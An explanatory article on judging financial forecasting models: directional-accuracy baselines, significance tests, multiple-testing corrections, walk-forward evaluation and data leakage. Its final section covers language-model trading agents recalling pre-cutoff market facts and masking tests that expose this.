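*A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (Saidd, 2026) compared nine kinds of neural network on hourly prices of four cryptocurrencies, four currency pairs and four share indexes. Of the 918 experiments, 270 tuned the settings and 648 trained the final models. The networks differed clearly in the size of their price errors, and one called ModernTCN had the lowest error in 18 of 24 comparisons.

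None of this carried over to direction. Mean directional accuracy was 50.08%, and the averages for each network, asset class and horizon ranged only from 49.58% to 50.92%. The measure covers each hourly step of the forecast, so a 24-hour forecast counts as 24 hourly forecasts, not one for the full day.

Saidd compares these results with 50% rather than with the always-up rule. At an hourly horizon the choice makes little difference. Applying the normal formula to Saidd's figures for the S&P 500's mean hourly return and volatility gives a base rate of about 50.3%. The true figure may be somewhat higher, as it was for daily returns, so the best index result, 50.92%, beats the always-up rule by a tiny margin at most.

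*A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (Sitaula and Opitz, 2026) compares forecasts of the S&P 500's next close with a rule that predicts no change in price. The forecasts used inputs including interest rates, unemployment, consumer sentiment and technical indicators, and the test covered 966 days from September 2021 to July 2025. Sitaula and Opitz trained 24 network designs 30 times each and measured the root mean squared error (RMSE), which gives large misses extra weight.

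Forecasting that the price would stay unchanged gave an RMSE of 53.16 index points, lower than the best network design's average of 53.97 and the best linear model's 54.63. Averaging the forecasts of ten networks reduced the error to 53.71, which was statistically indistinguishable from the no-change rule's. The rule's forecasts also had a correlation of 0.997 with the actual closes, so a chart in which a model's forecasts closely follow the index is not evidence of skill.

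These results concern the size of errors, and RMSE is poor at detecting directional skill. Suppose daily moves are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1% and no drift, and a forecaster gets 55% of directions right, on large and small moves alike. If the forecaster predicts a move of 0.5% each time, the RMSE is 1.08%, worse than the 1.00% from predicting no change. The best choice is to predict moves of 0.08%, which lowers the RMSE only to 0.997%. In Sitaula and Opitz's test, that would be a drop from 53.16 to about 53.0 points. The luckiest of their 180 runs with single-layer recurrent networks reached 52.99, although no design beat the "price unchanged" rule on average. Their benchmark therefore gives no reason to trust these networks' price forecasts, but it can't rule out a directional edge of a few percentage points.

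### Studies that report an edge

How large an edge is plausible? Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin (2026), in *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting*, note that published forecasts of daily returns on heavily traded shares typically explain less than 1% of the variance in new data. This share is called R². If forecasts and returns are jointly normal with a mean of zero, it converts into directional accuracy:

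directional accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√R²) / π

An R² of 1% corresponds to an accuracy of 53.2%. An accuracy of 55% requires an R² of 2.4%, and 65% requires 21%. The conversion is rough because it assumes normal returns and real returns are not normal, but it shows how quickly the required R² exceeds the usual range as the claimed accuracy rises.

Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin tested pretrained models on the stocks of five large US companies over 20 business days, with a forecast of zero return as the baseline. The pretrained models did better than networks trained from scratch in eight of ten comparisons. Their gains over the zero forecast were small, and were statistically significant only for the models Chronos on Amazon and Moirai-2.0 on Google. These comparisons measured the size of forecast errors, not whether the models predicted the right direction.

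An older result falls near the plausible range. In *Financial Fine-tuning a Large Time Series Model*, Fu, Hirano and Imajo (2024) continued training an earlier TimesFM on 100 million price points from a range of financial instruments. According to Cheung, the adapted model's directional accuracy was about 54% at short horizons. Fu and colleagues report that it predicted prices better than their baseline model and outperformed various benchmarks in mock trading. The value of 54% accuracy depends on the instrument. It would be a four-point edge for a currency pair that rises half the time, but almost no edge for the S&P 500, which has risen on 53.7% of days since 1951. Cheung's results for a newer TimesFM are too imprecise at short horizons to rule out a small edge of this kind.

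*A Statistical-Finance Benchmark for Same-Day Directional Stock Prediction* includes the always-up rule, which was right on 52.57% of the last 800 trading days of its SPY data. Repeating the last direction was right on 50.25%. LightGBM (another tree ensemble) beat the always-up rule by 0.3 percentage points, XGBoost by 5.9, a random forest by 8.6 and logistic regression, which was right on 71.09% of days, by 18.5. A rising market can't explain the larger margins. But the models predict the direction of the same day's close, so their accuracy depends on which of that day's prices they were given. Fang and colleagues' simple network, described earlier, was right 73% of the time largely because its inputs included the opening price. A fair baseline for such a model would use the direction of the move from the previous close to the open as its forecast.

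In *Stock Market Prediction Using Node Transformer Architecture Integrated with BERT Sentiment Analysis*, Al Ridhawi, Haj Ali and Al Osman (2026) claim 65% accuracy in predicting the next day's direction. Their model combines prices, links between companies and the sentiment of social media posts, and they tested it on 20 current members of the S&P 500 from 2017 to 2025. They compare its directional accuracy with that of a random forecast, 50%. They don't report the accuracy of always predicting a rise, but for large companies at a one-day horizon it would probably be only a few points above 50%, so most of the model's claimed advantage would remain.

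The same paper's comparison with a forecast of "price unchanged" raises more doubt. Al Ridhawi and colleagues report that their model's RMSE was 0.59 times that of this baseline. Squaring the ratio gives 0.35, so the model would have explained about 65% of the variance in price changes, when less than 1% is typical. Even ARIMA, a standard linear model, had a ratio of 0.89 in their test, which means it would have explained about 21%. Under the normal formula, an R² of 65% should also produce a directional accuracy of around 80%, well above the 65% they report. These figures are so far from those of other studies, including Sitaula and Opitz's, that a reader should look for a flaw in the test before believing that the model has an edge.

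The highest of these claims has a more ordinary explanation. *Enhancing OHLC Data with Timing Features* (Tepelyan, 2025), a study from the data company Bloomberg, predicted whether a share's volume-weighted average price would be higher over the next minute than over the current one. On actively traded US shares in November and December 2021, the best model was right 72.3% of the time, and 88% of the time in the tenth of cases where it predicted the largest moves. Tepelyan gives no baseline for direction, but the typical change was close to zero, so the always-up rule would have scored about 50%.

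That still isn't the right comparison, because part of the change has already happened when the minute ends:

change in average = (last price − current average) + (next average − last price)

The first bracket is known at the time of the forecast. If prices move at random and trading is spread evenly over each minute, the two brackets have equal variance. The first bracket then explains half of the total variance, and the formula above gives a directional accuracy of 75%. Anyone could achieve this by forecasting "up" whenever the last price is above the current average, without being able to predict where the price will go next.

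Real trades are noisier because the last one may have happened at either the buying or the selling price. Tepelyan found that the first bracket, used to forecast the size of the change, did worse than forecasting no change. The study doesn't report how accurately the bracket predicts direction, which would be the most useful baseline here. Tepelyan explains that a trader can't directly profit from such a forecast without having already traded near the current average.

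### What the results say about market efficiency

The weak form of the efficient-market hypothesis holds that prices already reflect everything in past prices, so nobody can use that history to earn more than a fair reward for the risk they take. Rises can still outnumber falls in an efficient market, because investors expect to be paid for holding risky shares. An always-up rule that is right 70% of the time is therefore not evidence against the hypothesis.

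Positive excess accuracy is not enough to refute market efficiency either. Changes in volatility and skewness can make direction partly predictable without allowing abnormal profits, and averages such as Tepelyan's are predictable even when prices follow a random walk. A challenge to efficiency needs evidence of returns that a trader could have earned, after costs and adjusted for risk.

Failed models are weak evidence that stock direction is unpredictable. Cheung's and Saidd's networks used only past prices or trading data, at particular horizons, and a different model might find what they missed. Saidd adds that the training method could produce an accuracy near 50%. The networks were trained to minimise squared errors, which favours forecasts close to zero when returns are hard to predict. Whether such a forecast is slightly positive or negative is mostly noise. Saidd therefore treats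 the 50.08% accuracy as compatible with market efficiency at an hourly horizon, but not as a test of it.

Selective publication can also make stock forecasts look worse or better than they are. A fund has a strong incentive to keep a profitable forecast private, while a researcher who tries many models has an incentive to publish the one that worked.

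## Testing whether the edge could be luck

A model that scores 2 or 3 points above the always-up rule may have skill, or its forecasts may have matched the test days by luck. A statistical test estimates how often luck alone would produce such a score. This estimate is misleading if the test treats related forecasts as independent, or if the model is the best of many the researcher tried.

### How many days a small edge needs

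If each forecast is independent and has a chance p of being right, accuracy over n days has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured accuracy. For 800 days and an accuracy near 50%, this margin is about 3.5 percentage points, so a model that was right 53% of the time could have a true accuracy from 49.5% to 56.5%.

A bootstrap gives a similar interval without the formula. The researcher draws test days at random, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, recomputes the accuracy, and repeats this many times. *A Statistical-Finance Benchmark for Same-Day Directional Stock Prediction* used 1,000 such samples for its XGBoost model, which was right on 58.45% of days, and got an interval of 54.94% to 62.08%. The formula gives 55.0% to 61.9%. The same model was right every time it predicted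 a move of 3% or more, but there were only five such days. The probability of guessing all five correctly by flipping a coin is 1 in 32, and the exact 95% interval for the model's accuracy on those days runs from 48% to 100%.

The power of a test is its chance of detecting an edge that really exists. To have 80% power against a true edge of d over a 50% coin toss, at the usual 5% significance level, a forecaster needs

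n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d²

| True edge over 50% | Daily forecasts needed | Years of trading days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 19,600 | 78 |
| 2 points | 4,900 | 19 |
| 3 points | 2,200 | 9 |
| 5 points | 780 | 3 |
| 10 points | 200 | Under 1 |

A test on 800 days has only about 20% power to detect a 2-point edge, so a non-significant result is weak evidence against one. A significant result isn't reliable either. If researchers test 1,000 models on 800 days each, and 100 have a true 2-point edge, about 20 of those 100 will score significantly above 50%, and so will about 22 of the 900 without any skill. More than half of the significant results would be due to luck, and the skilled models among them would look better than they are, because a model must score about 53.5% to reach significance.

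One in ten may be too high a guess. *An Open Benchmark for Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Methods across Financial Markets* (2026), from the US Office of Financial Research, tested about a dozen methods on shares, bonds, currencies, commodities and other assets, and found returns "near unforecastable" with every family of methods. These methods used only each series' own past values.

### Do the forecasts carry any information?

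Comparing accuracy with 50% is the wrong test when rises outnumber falls. Pesaran and Timmermann (1992), in *A Simple Nonparametric Test of Predictive Performance*, instead compared it with the accuracy that unrelated forecasts would have if they said "up" equally often. With b as the share of rises and q as the share of "up" forecasts, that accuracy is

P* = bq + (1 − b)(1 − q)

and the test statistic, with P as the model's actual accuracy, is

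PT = (P − P*) / √(V − W)

V = P*(1 − P*)/n

W = [(2b − 1)²q(1 − q) + (2q − 1)²b(1 − b)]/n + 4bq(1 − b)(1 − q)/n²

V is the variance of the accuracy when P* is known. Subtracting W accounts for estimating P* from the same data. If forecasts and outcomes are unrelated, PT follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, so values beyond ±1.96 are significant at the 5% level. The version in statsmodels, a Python statistics library, omits the last term of W, which makes almost no difference unless the sample is very small. Its default test is two-sided, so a model that is reliably wrong can also produce a significant result.

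Model A is an invented model with 297 true positives, 216 false positives, 233 false negatives and 254 true negatives. Its b is 0.530 and its q is 0.513, so P* is 50.1%. Its actual accuracy is 55.1%, which gives a PT of 3.2. Forecasts unrelated to the outcomes would give a PT at least that far from zero about 15 times in 10,000, so this is strong evidence of an association between Model A's forecasts and the outcomes.

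*Testing Dependence among Serially Correlated Multi-Category Variables* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that PT is very nearly √n times the MCC, the correlation between forecast and actual direction. Model A's MCC of 0.10 times √1,000 again gives 3.2. An MCC is therefore significant if it exceeds about 1.96/√n, which is 0.06 for 1,000 independent days and 0.12 for 250. Like the MCC, PT is undefined for the always-up rule.

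A similar but older test, published by Roy Henriksson and Robert Merton in 1981, checks whether fund managers can time the market. It adds the share of rises forecast correctly to the share of falls forecast correctly. Without timing ability, the sum is 1 on average, however often the manager forecasts "up". Model A's sum is 0.560 + 0.540 = 1.10, twice its balanced accuracy. To get a probability, Henriksson and Merton hold the number of rises and the number of "up" forecasts fixed. If 513 "up" forecasts were scattered at random over 1,000 days with 530 rises, about 272 would be correct on average, and the chance of 297 or more being correct would be about 0.0009. With two classes and a large sample, this test and PT nearly always agree.

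With three classes, such as up, flat and down, a chi-squared test of independence can no longer replace the Pesaran–Timmermann (PT) test. The chi-squared test checks whether forecasts and outcomes are related, which they can be even if the forecasts are right no more often than chance. Only the PT test checks whether the forecasts are right more often than chance.

### Do they beat the always-up rule?

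McNemar's test compares two forecasts on the same days. Days on which both were right or both were wrong can't separate them, so the test uses only the days on which exactly one was right. If the two are equally accurate, each of those days is like a coin toss. With n₁ days won by one forecast and n₂ by the other,

z = (n₁ − n₂) / √(n₁ + n₂)

A model beats the always-up rule on its true negatives and loses to it on its false negatives. For Model A, z is (254 − 233)/√487 = 0.95, which gives a p-value of about 0.34. Two equally accurate forecasts would differ by at least this much about a third of the time.

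The two results don't conflict. Model A's "down" forecasts were right 52.2% of the time, while falls made up only 47.0% of all days, so the forecasts carry information. PT measures this gain, along with the matching gain on "up" forecasts. But Model A beats the always-up rule only if more than 50% of its "down" forecasts are right, and 52.2% on 487 days is too close to 50% to rule out luck. If Model A's rates stayed the same, a McNemar test would need about 8,700 days, or 34 years, to have 80% power.

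The two tests can give significant results in opposite directions. The earlier model, which correctly predicts 60% of rises and 60% of falls in a market with a 70% base rate, would have a PT of 5.8 over 1,000 days. But on the days where its forecasts differ from the always-up rule, the rule would be right on 280 and the model on 180, giving a z of −4.7.

The SPY benchmark contains a real case like Model A. Its published accuracy, precision and recall are enough to rebuild each tree model's confusion matrix and run both tests.

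| Model | PT | True negatives | False negatives | McNemar p-value against always "up" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (invented) | 3.2 | 254 | 233 | 0.34 |
| LightGBM | 3.0 | 317 | 315 | 0.94 |
| XGBoost | 5.5 | 285 | 238 | 0.04 |
| Random forest | 6.7 | 270 | 201 | 0.001 |

LightGBM's forecasts are related to the outcomes, but LightGBM was right on only two more days out of 799 than a rule that always predicts a rise. The random forest's lead is unlikely to be luck. However, all these models had the day's opening price, and no significance test corrects for that advantage.

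McNemar's test can also compare two models. The random forest was right on 22 more days than XGBoost, and the SPY benchmark reports a p-value of 0.076 for this difference. A test that treated the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of days would give about 0.26. The paired test is more sensitive because the models were right or wrong together on most days, and pairing removes much of that shared luck.

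### Overlapping horizons and correlated shares

All these calculations assume independent observations. Daily forecasts of a stock's direction over the next 20 trading days violate this assumption, because today's outcome and tomorrow's share 19 of their 20 days. One crash can turn 20 labels in a row to "down", and a model that happened to predict "down" throughout that month gets credit for 20 correct forecasts.

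How much the overlap adds to the uncertainty depends on how often the forecasts change. If returns are normal with no drift and the forecasts rarely change, 1,000 overlapping 20-day forecasts give about as much information as 70 independent ones. The 95% interval is then about 12 percentage points either side of the measured accuracy, instead of 3. If the forecasts flip at random from day to day, the overlap has little effect, because a correct forecast one day no longer makes a correct forecast the next day more likely.

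Persistence of this kind typically makes the PT test reject too often, as Pesaran and Timmermann warn. One remedy is to first regress the actual direction (1 for a rise, 0 for a fall) on the forecast direction. For Model A the slope is 0.10, because prices rose after 57.9% of "up" forecasts and 47.8% of "down" forecasts. Dividing the slope by its standard error gives 3.2, as before. The forecaster then recomputes the standard error with the Newey–West method, which allows for correlation between errors up to a chosen number of days apart and gives less weight to longer gaps. In Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations, tests that ignored strong serial correlation rejected far too often, while a version that added past values to the regression generally had the right error rate.

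Shares that move together cause the same problem within a single day. If a model forecasts the same direction for 500 shares each day, and the returns of any two shares have a correlation of 0.3, the 500 forecasts carry about as much information as five independent ones. Adding more shares can't raise that number above 5.2. Over 250 days, the 95% interval for accuracy is 2.7 percentage points either side, ten times as wide as it would be if all 125,000 rows were independent. Forecasts that rank shares against each other are much less affected, because the market's common move cancels out.

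This casts some doubt on a standard result, the StockNet model's MCC of 0.081. The test set covers three months and, if cases are spread evenly, about 3,300 share-days. If every case were independent, PT would be about 4.7. But an MCC of 0.081 is significant only if the test set is equivalent to at least 585 independent cases, or about nine a day. With the correlation assumed above and forecasts that all point the same way, it would be equivalent to about five a day. The true figure depends on how varied the forecasts were, which can't be determined from the published scores.

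Pooling shares doesn't fully solve the problem in training either. Barendse and Cheng (2026), in *Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning*, call pooling "no panacea" because the uncertainty from estimating a model's return forecasts can remain large when shares have inputs in common or move together. They applied a corrected test to Sharpe ratios (average return above the risk-free rate, divided by volatility) in the setting of a well-known 2020 study by Gu, Kelly and Xiu. No strategy that timed the whole market did significantly better than any benchmark, but the strongest gains from buying the shares with the best forecasts and betting against those with the worst remained significant. This would be expected if comparing shares gives more independent evidence than timing an index, although the underlying signal may also be stronger.

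A block bootstrap deals with both kinds of dependence. The researcher resamples runs of consecutive days instead of single days, and keeps all the shares for a given day together:

1. Choose a block length at least as long as the forecast horizon.
2. Draw blocks at random, with replacement, until they fill a period as long as the original test.
3. Compute the excess accuracy over that artificial period.
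4. Repeat several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Each block keeps crashes, streaks and common moves intact, so the interval widens to reflect them. Long blocks preserve more of the dependence but leave fewer blocks to draw from. With 1,000 days and 40-day blocks, there are only 25 separate blocks, which makes the interval itself unreliable.

No resampling method can make up for a lack of data. Cheung used both a block bootstrap and McNemar's test on TimesFM, but at the 128-day horizon some test periods had only three or five windows on which the model and the always-up rule differed. With five such windows, the p-value is 0.06 even if the model is right on all of them.

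### The best of many models

Picking the best of many models can make one without skill appear to have an edge. On 250 days with equal numbers of rises and falls, a model without skill has an expected accuracy of 50%, with a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. If a researcher tries 100 such models and keeps the best, its expected accuracy on those days is about 58%.

| Skill-less models tried | Average best score, 250 days | Average best score, 1,000 days | Chance that at least one is significantly above 50% |
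|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 54% | 52% | 12% |
| 100 | 58% | 54% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 55% | Almost 100% |

The scores in the table are for models whose errors are independent. A hundred versions of one network make many of the same forecasts, so the best of them will usually score lower than the table shows.

Buczynski, Cuzzolin and Sahakian (2021), in *A review of machine learning experiments in equity investment decision-making*, reviewed 27 published experiments and identified 15 that had run several configurations in the testing phase and gave a usable count. The average number of configurations was 70.7 and the median was 5. No paper stated that it had tested only one. Several ran significance tests, but only on the results they had already picked, which defeats the purpose.

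Buczynski and colleagues conclude that at least those 15 papers have no practical value. That seems too harsh for the typical case, since a reader who knows a score is the best of five can correct for it. Selection also can't explain the highest scores Buczynski and colleagues list. Four of the nine studies that reported directional accuracy had figures between 70% and 86%, far above what the best of 100 models would reach by luck on a year of data. Those scores need another explanation, such as a long horizon in a rising market or a flaw in the test.

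### Correcting for the search

The cleanest remedy is to test the model on data that played no part in choosing it. Under the rule set out in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (2025), the researcher chooses the model's settings on validation data, freezes them, and then evaluates the model on a later sample. A large drop from the validation score to the test score suggests that the search was too wide or that the data changed. The protection disappears if the researcher sees a poor test score, adjusts the model and tests again on the same days.

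Researchers can also name their main comparison in advance. Cheung did this for one question, whether a separate TimesFM model for each industry sector would predict prices at 128 days better than a single model. The sector models did worse in all three test periods, and significantly worse in two.

When many models have been tested on the same days, the simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. With 100 models and 250 days, the best model would need to be right on about 61% of days. Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin studied five shares and found two significant gains for pretrained models. Even with only one test per share, each gain would need an uncorrected p-value below 0.01 to remain significant after the correction.

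Some results are too strong to put down to luck, even after any plausible correction for the number of configurations tried. *XGBoost Forecasting of NEPSE Index Log Returns with Walk Forward Validation* (2026) reports that its best configuration predicted the direction of Nepal's share index correctly 65.15% of the time, with a PT of 4.82. Forecasts unrelated to the actual direction would produce a value that extreme about 1.4 times in a million, so a search through 1,000 configurations wouldn't account for it. But the study also reports explained variance of 15% to 26%, when under 1% is normal for heavily traded shares. Slow price adjustment in a small market might explain this, though simple linear models should pick up much of that effect, and their directional accuracy was only 52% to 55%. Even with luck ruled out, a reader should check the test design before accepting the result.

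Bonferroni's correction is too strict when models resemble each other. Halbert White's reality check, published in 2000, accounts for this resemblance. The researcher computes each model's average gain over a benchmark, such as the always-up rule, and notes the largest. The researcher then resamples the data with a block bootstrap, using the same days for every model. In each new sample, the researcher subtracts each model's original average gain from its new one, so that no model has a true advantage, and records the largest difference. The p-value is the share of samples in which this largest difference is at least as large as the best model's actual gain. The gains of a hundred near-copies of one model rise and fall together across the samples, so the copies count as little more than one model. The result is valid only if the researcher includes every model tried, even the abandoned ones.

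Sullivan, Timmermann and White applied the check in 1999 to thousands of technical trading rules, using a century of daily prices for the Dow Jones index. The best rule's performance up to 1986 remained significant after the correction but did not continue over the following ten years.

False-discovery control suits a forecaster who screens many shares or models and can tolerate a few mistakes among those selected. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the kth of m with 0.05k/m, and accepts every result up to the last one that passes. On average, no more than 5% of accepted results should be false. Suppose ten models have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.030 and six above 0.10. The first four limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020, so the procedure accepts three models, while Bonferroni's correction accepts only one. Cheung used the procedure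 when comparing the price errors of the adapted and original TimesFM. On shares kept out of training, the adapted model was significantly better in 12 of 21 comparisons for the S&P 500 and 4 of 21 for the NASDAQ-100.

David Bailey, Marcos López de Prado and their co-authors studied the same problem in backtests, which are simulations of a trading strategy on past data. They call it backtest overfitting: the search finds a strategy that fits the accidents of one price history. Their approximation for the best of N skill-less strategies, in standard errors above the average, is

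(1 − γ)Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γΦ⁻¹(1 − 1/(eN))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. For N = 100 this is 2.5, which is where the 58% comes from. For Sharpe ratios, it implies that someone with five years of data who tries about 45 independent strategies can expect the best to show an annual Sharpe ratio of 1, even if all are worthless. Their "deflated" Sharpe ratio tests a strategy against this expected maximum instead of zero.

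They also proposed a way to estimate the probability of overfitting directly. The researcher cuts the backtest period into an even number of blocks, finds the best strategy on half of them, and checks its rank on the other half. The researcher repeats this for every possible split, and the estimate is the share of splits in which the winner falls below the median on the other half. A share near 50% means that the ranking in one half doesn't predict the ranking in the other.

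### A thousand versions of the same study

Even a researcher who runs only one model may benefit from selection, because other design choices would have been equally reasonable. Chen, Hanauer and Kalsbach measured how much such choices matter in a 2024 study of US shares. They varied seven, including the algorithm, the target variable and the training window, and built all 1,056 resulting models. Each month from 1987 to 2021, each model's portfolio bought the tenth of shares with the highest forecasts and bet against the tenth with the lowest.

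According to Quantpedia's *Design Choices in ML and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, average returns ranged from 0.13% to 1.98% a month depending on the model's design, and $1 invested in 1987 became between $0.94 and $2,652. The spread of results across designs, known as the non-standard error, was 1.59 times the ordinary standard error. If the two errors are independent, the total uncertainty is nearly twice what a normal confidence interval shows. Robeco, the fund manager that employs Hanauer, notes in *Better by design* (2024) that the returns are before trading costs.

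These results don't look like pure luck. Models without skill would have had a mix of positive and negative average returns, but even the worst design's average was positive. It is hard to conclude anything from the best design's return, however, because that design used predictors before researchers had published them, which an investor in 1987 could hardly have known to do. Restricting models to published predictors cut the average monthly return by 0.52 points. Performance also weakened across the models after 2004.

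A second study, by Lalwani, Meshram and Jindal, reached a similar conclusion. Quantpedia's *The Impact of Methodological Choices on Machine Learning Portfolios* reports that across 1,152 strategies, the non-standard error was often larger than the standard error, and it remained sizeable after they fixed some of the most influential methodological choices. A common recommendation is to identify those choices on a small scale first, then at least report how the results vary with them.

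Results can also depend on an algorithm's hyperparameters, the settings that the researcher fixes before training, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of layers in a network. In *Overhyped?*, Timmermann describes tests on a large set of US shares in which some hyperparameter choices virtually guaranteed good forecasts on new data and others poor ones. Choosing settings on earlier validation data did not fully solve the problem, because the outcome still depended on the range of settings the researcher searched. Many published studies don't say how the researchers set that range. If they chose it after seeing which settings worked in the test period, the test data influenced the choice of model, and the number of models in the paper understates how many they tried.

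The best protection against luck is to test a model on data that did not exist when the researchers made their choices. CXO Advisory reports that in *All Sizzle, No Steak!* (2026), Janisch, Dreyer and colleagues retested models from influential machine-learning portfolio studies on other samples and on data extended through 2023. If gains shrink in such a retest, the original study may have selected lucky results, but investors trading on the published results could also have reduced the gains.

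## Testing in time order and keeping future information out

A significance test can show that a score is too high to be luck, but not that the model used only information available at the time. If the inputs include tomorrow's prices, the score will be high and highly significant. The basic protection is to test the model in chronological order.

### A walk-forward test, step by step

A walk-forward test imitates someone who fits a model, uses it for a while and refits it as new data arrive. With daily data from 2006 to 2025 and yearly retraining, the steps are:

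1. Fit the model on 2006 to 2015, and make every choice that depends on data (scaling, inputs, class weights, threshold) using those years only.
2. Freeze everything, forecast each day of 2016 and store the forecasts.
3. Add 2016 to the training data, refit and forecast 2017.
4. Continue until the data run out, then score the stored forecasts together and year by year.

The training window here expands. In a rolling window, the oldest year drops out whenever a new one enters, which helps if old patterns no longer hold but leaves fewer examples to learn from.

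Naribole uses five expanding windows on data from 2006 to February 2024 to choose a model's settings, and keeps the following two years for the final test. Naribole also warns against changing the evaluation days as the training set grows when measuring how a score depends on the amount of training data. Days used for evaluation at one training size would become training days at another, so the last window should serve as the evaluation set for every size.

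Labels that span several days need a gap between training and test data. Suppose a forecaster at the close of day 1,000 wants to predict the direction over the next 20 trading days. The label for day 999 depends on the close of day 1,019, which is still in the future. The latest day with a known label is day 980, so the forecaster must leave out days 981 to 999. In general,

last training day = first test day − horizon

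With a one-day horizon, no training examples have to be removed. Inputs calculated from past data, such as a 200-day average price, don't require a gap between the training and test periods either, because a live user would also have had them.

Some forecasters also train on data from after the test period to get more use out of a short history. They need to remove training examples on both sides of the test period whose labels overlap with it. They should also leave out some days right after the test period (an "embargo"), because the inputs for those days still contain returns from the test period.

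### Leaks from splitting and preparing the data

Standard cross-validation shuffles the days into, say, five groups, trains on four and tests on the fifth. A model can then forecast March 2020 after training on June 2020.

Overlapping labels can greatly inflate accuracy when the data is split at random. If returns are normal with no drift, two neighbouring 20-day labels agree 90% of the time, so a model can reach 90% accuracy by copying a neighbour's label. With five random groups, at least one of a day's two neighbours is in the training data 96% of the time. The model can match the two days without their dates because any slow-moving input, such as the distance from the 200-day average, is nearly the same on both. Repeating the test in time order, with a gap between the training and test data, exposes the leak because accuracy falls from 90% to about 50%.

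Scaling the inputs before splitting the data is a milder problem. Forecasters often subtract an input's mean and divide by its standard deviation, and if they compute these over the whole history, the training inputs contain a little information about the test years. This hardly matters for daily returns, but it does matter for a price rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A value of 1 marks the highest price in the whole history, so no later price can exceed it. Choosing inputs by their correlation with the label over all years is worse, because the test labels then affect the choice of model.

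Oversampling before the split puts copies of the same rare day, or SMOTE's blends of it, into both training and test data. A forecaster can detect this by replacing the real labels with random ones and rerunning the whole procedure. Random labels leave nothing to learn, so a score clearly above the no-information level must come from the copies or blends.

A broader version of this check replaces the real prices with a simulated series that has no predictable pattern. The forecaster runs this series through every step, from preparing the inputs to computing the score. If the model still seems to have an edge, the procedure has a leak.

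### Leaks already in the data

Choosing stocks from a list of today's large companies leaks future information into a test on past data, because the list leaves out companies that have since failed or shrunk. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) tested trading programs built on language models, using 56 large US companies in three periods. Holding all 56 in equal amounts gained 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for SPY. In 2022 it lost 12.4% while SPY lost 18.6%, and in 2026, up to early November, it gained 11.4% while SPY gained 12.1%.

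One would expect a list drawn up with hindsight to show a large advantage in the oldest period and none in the newest, although equal weighting also affects the comparison. Such a list also makes any direction model that mostly predicts "up" look better than it is.

Comparing each share with the average of the same list removes much of the distortion. A companion study, Wang (2026), *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, measured returns for 88 combinations of news type and holding period. Fourteen were significant when compared with SPY, but only four when compared with the average of the 56 companies, which is about as many as chance alone would produce. The full remedy is to use the index's members on each past date, including companies that later left the market.

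Revised data and publication delays can also let future information into a test. Statistics offices correct figures such as economic growth for months or years, and most databases keep only the latest version. Company accounts for a quarter ending in March might not appear until May, but a database files them under March.

Lou, Polk and Skouras (2026), in *The Day Destroys the Night, Night Extends the Day*, keep future information out of the price-earnings ratio they use to forecast the US market. They delay the earnings figures by a quarter and remove interpolated values, which fill the months between two reports. If a straight line connects the December and March figures, the January value already contains a third of the change up to March.

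Even past prices can contain information from the future. If a share splits ten for one, data providers divide all its earlier prices by ten. Companies tend to split their shares after large gains, so a very low price in old data is a sign of later gains. Using returns instead of price levels as inputs avoids this.

A test of trading on news needs the time each headline was published as well as the date. Wang used 2026 data to test a simple rule that buys a share for one day after a headline reports good results or a better outlook, and bets against it after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by date and traded from close to close. It lost 0.07% per trade when Wang used each headline's publication time and traded at the next opening. The difference came mainly from 178 headlines published after the market had closed. Trades on these headlines seemed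 to earn 1.03% each when matched by date, because the test traded at a closing price set before the news came out.

Wang also describes an automatic check for this kind of leak. It replaces every price and headline after a chosen day with random ones, rebuilds the inputs, and compares them with the originals up to that day. Any difference means future data reached the model. Wang planted four kinds of leak in each of 12 recorded runs, and the check caught all 48 when the chosen days were days when the trading programs made decisions. With days at fixed points in the period, it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 runs, because the trading programs made decisions only every fifth day and none of the fixed points fell on a decision day.

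This check works for any forecasting program, but it can't detect a list of surviving companies or information inside the model itself.

### Language models that have read about the test period

A language model trained on text up to 2025 has processed many articles about which shares rose in 2022. Testing it on 2022 in strict time order doesn't keep this information out, because the model already learned it in training.

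*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes one study in which models could recall exact index levels and returns from before their training cutoff (the date when their training text ends) but none from after it. In another study, the Sharpe ratios of language-model trading programs fell by 51% to 62% after the cutoff. Part of such a fall could come from a market that was harder to trade, so a better test runs the same model on the same days with and without the names and dates.

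Zhu, Zhao and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the AI company Stepfun built such a test in *From Knowing to Doing* (2026). Language models traded shares in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, using only prices, trading volumes and figures computed from them. The masked version replaced company codes with aliases such as "asset_0006" and dates with day numbers, but kept the returns and volatilities the same.

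To check the masking, Zhu and colleagues asked ten models to identify 200 masked cases. The best model included the right company in its five guesses in 10.2% of cases. No model identified both the company and the date (to within seven trading days) in more than 1.5% of cases.

They then ran one model, Step-3.5-Flash, with and without masking. When it received real company codes but no market data, it still traded, with a median return of −0.16%. When it received aliases and no market data, it stayed in cash. With real codes and price data, its stated reasons for buying included facts missing from the data, such as Kweichow Moutai's position as a "liquor leader". With aliases and price data, its reasons referred only to figures such as recent returns and volatility.

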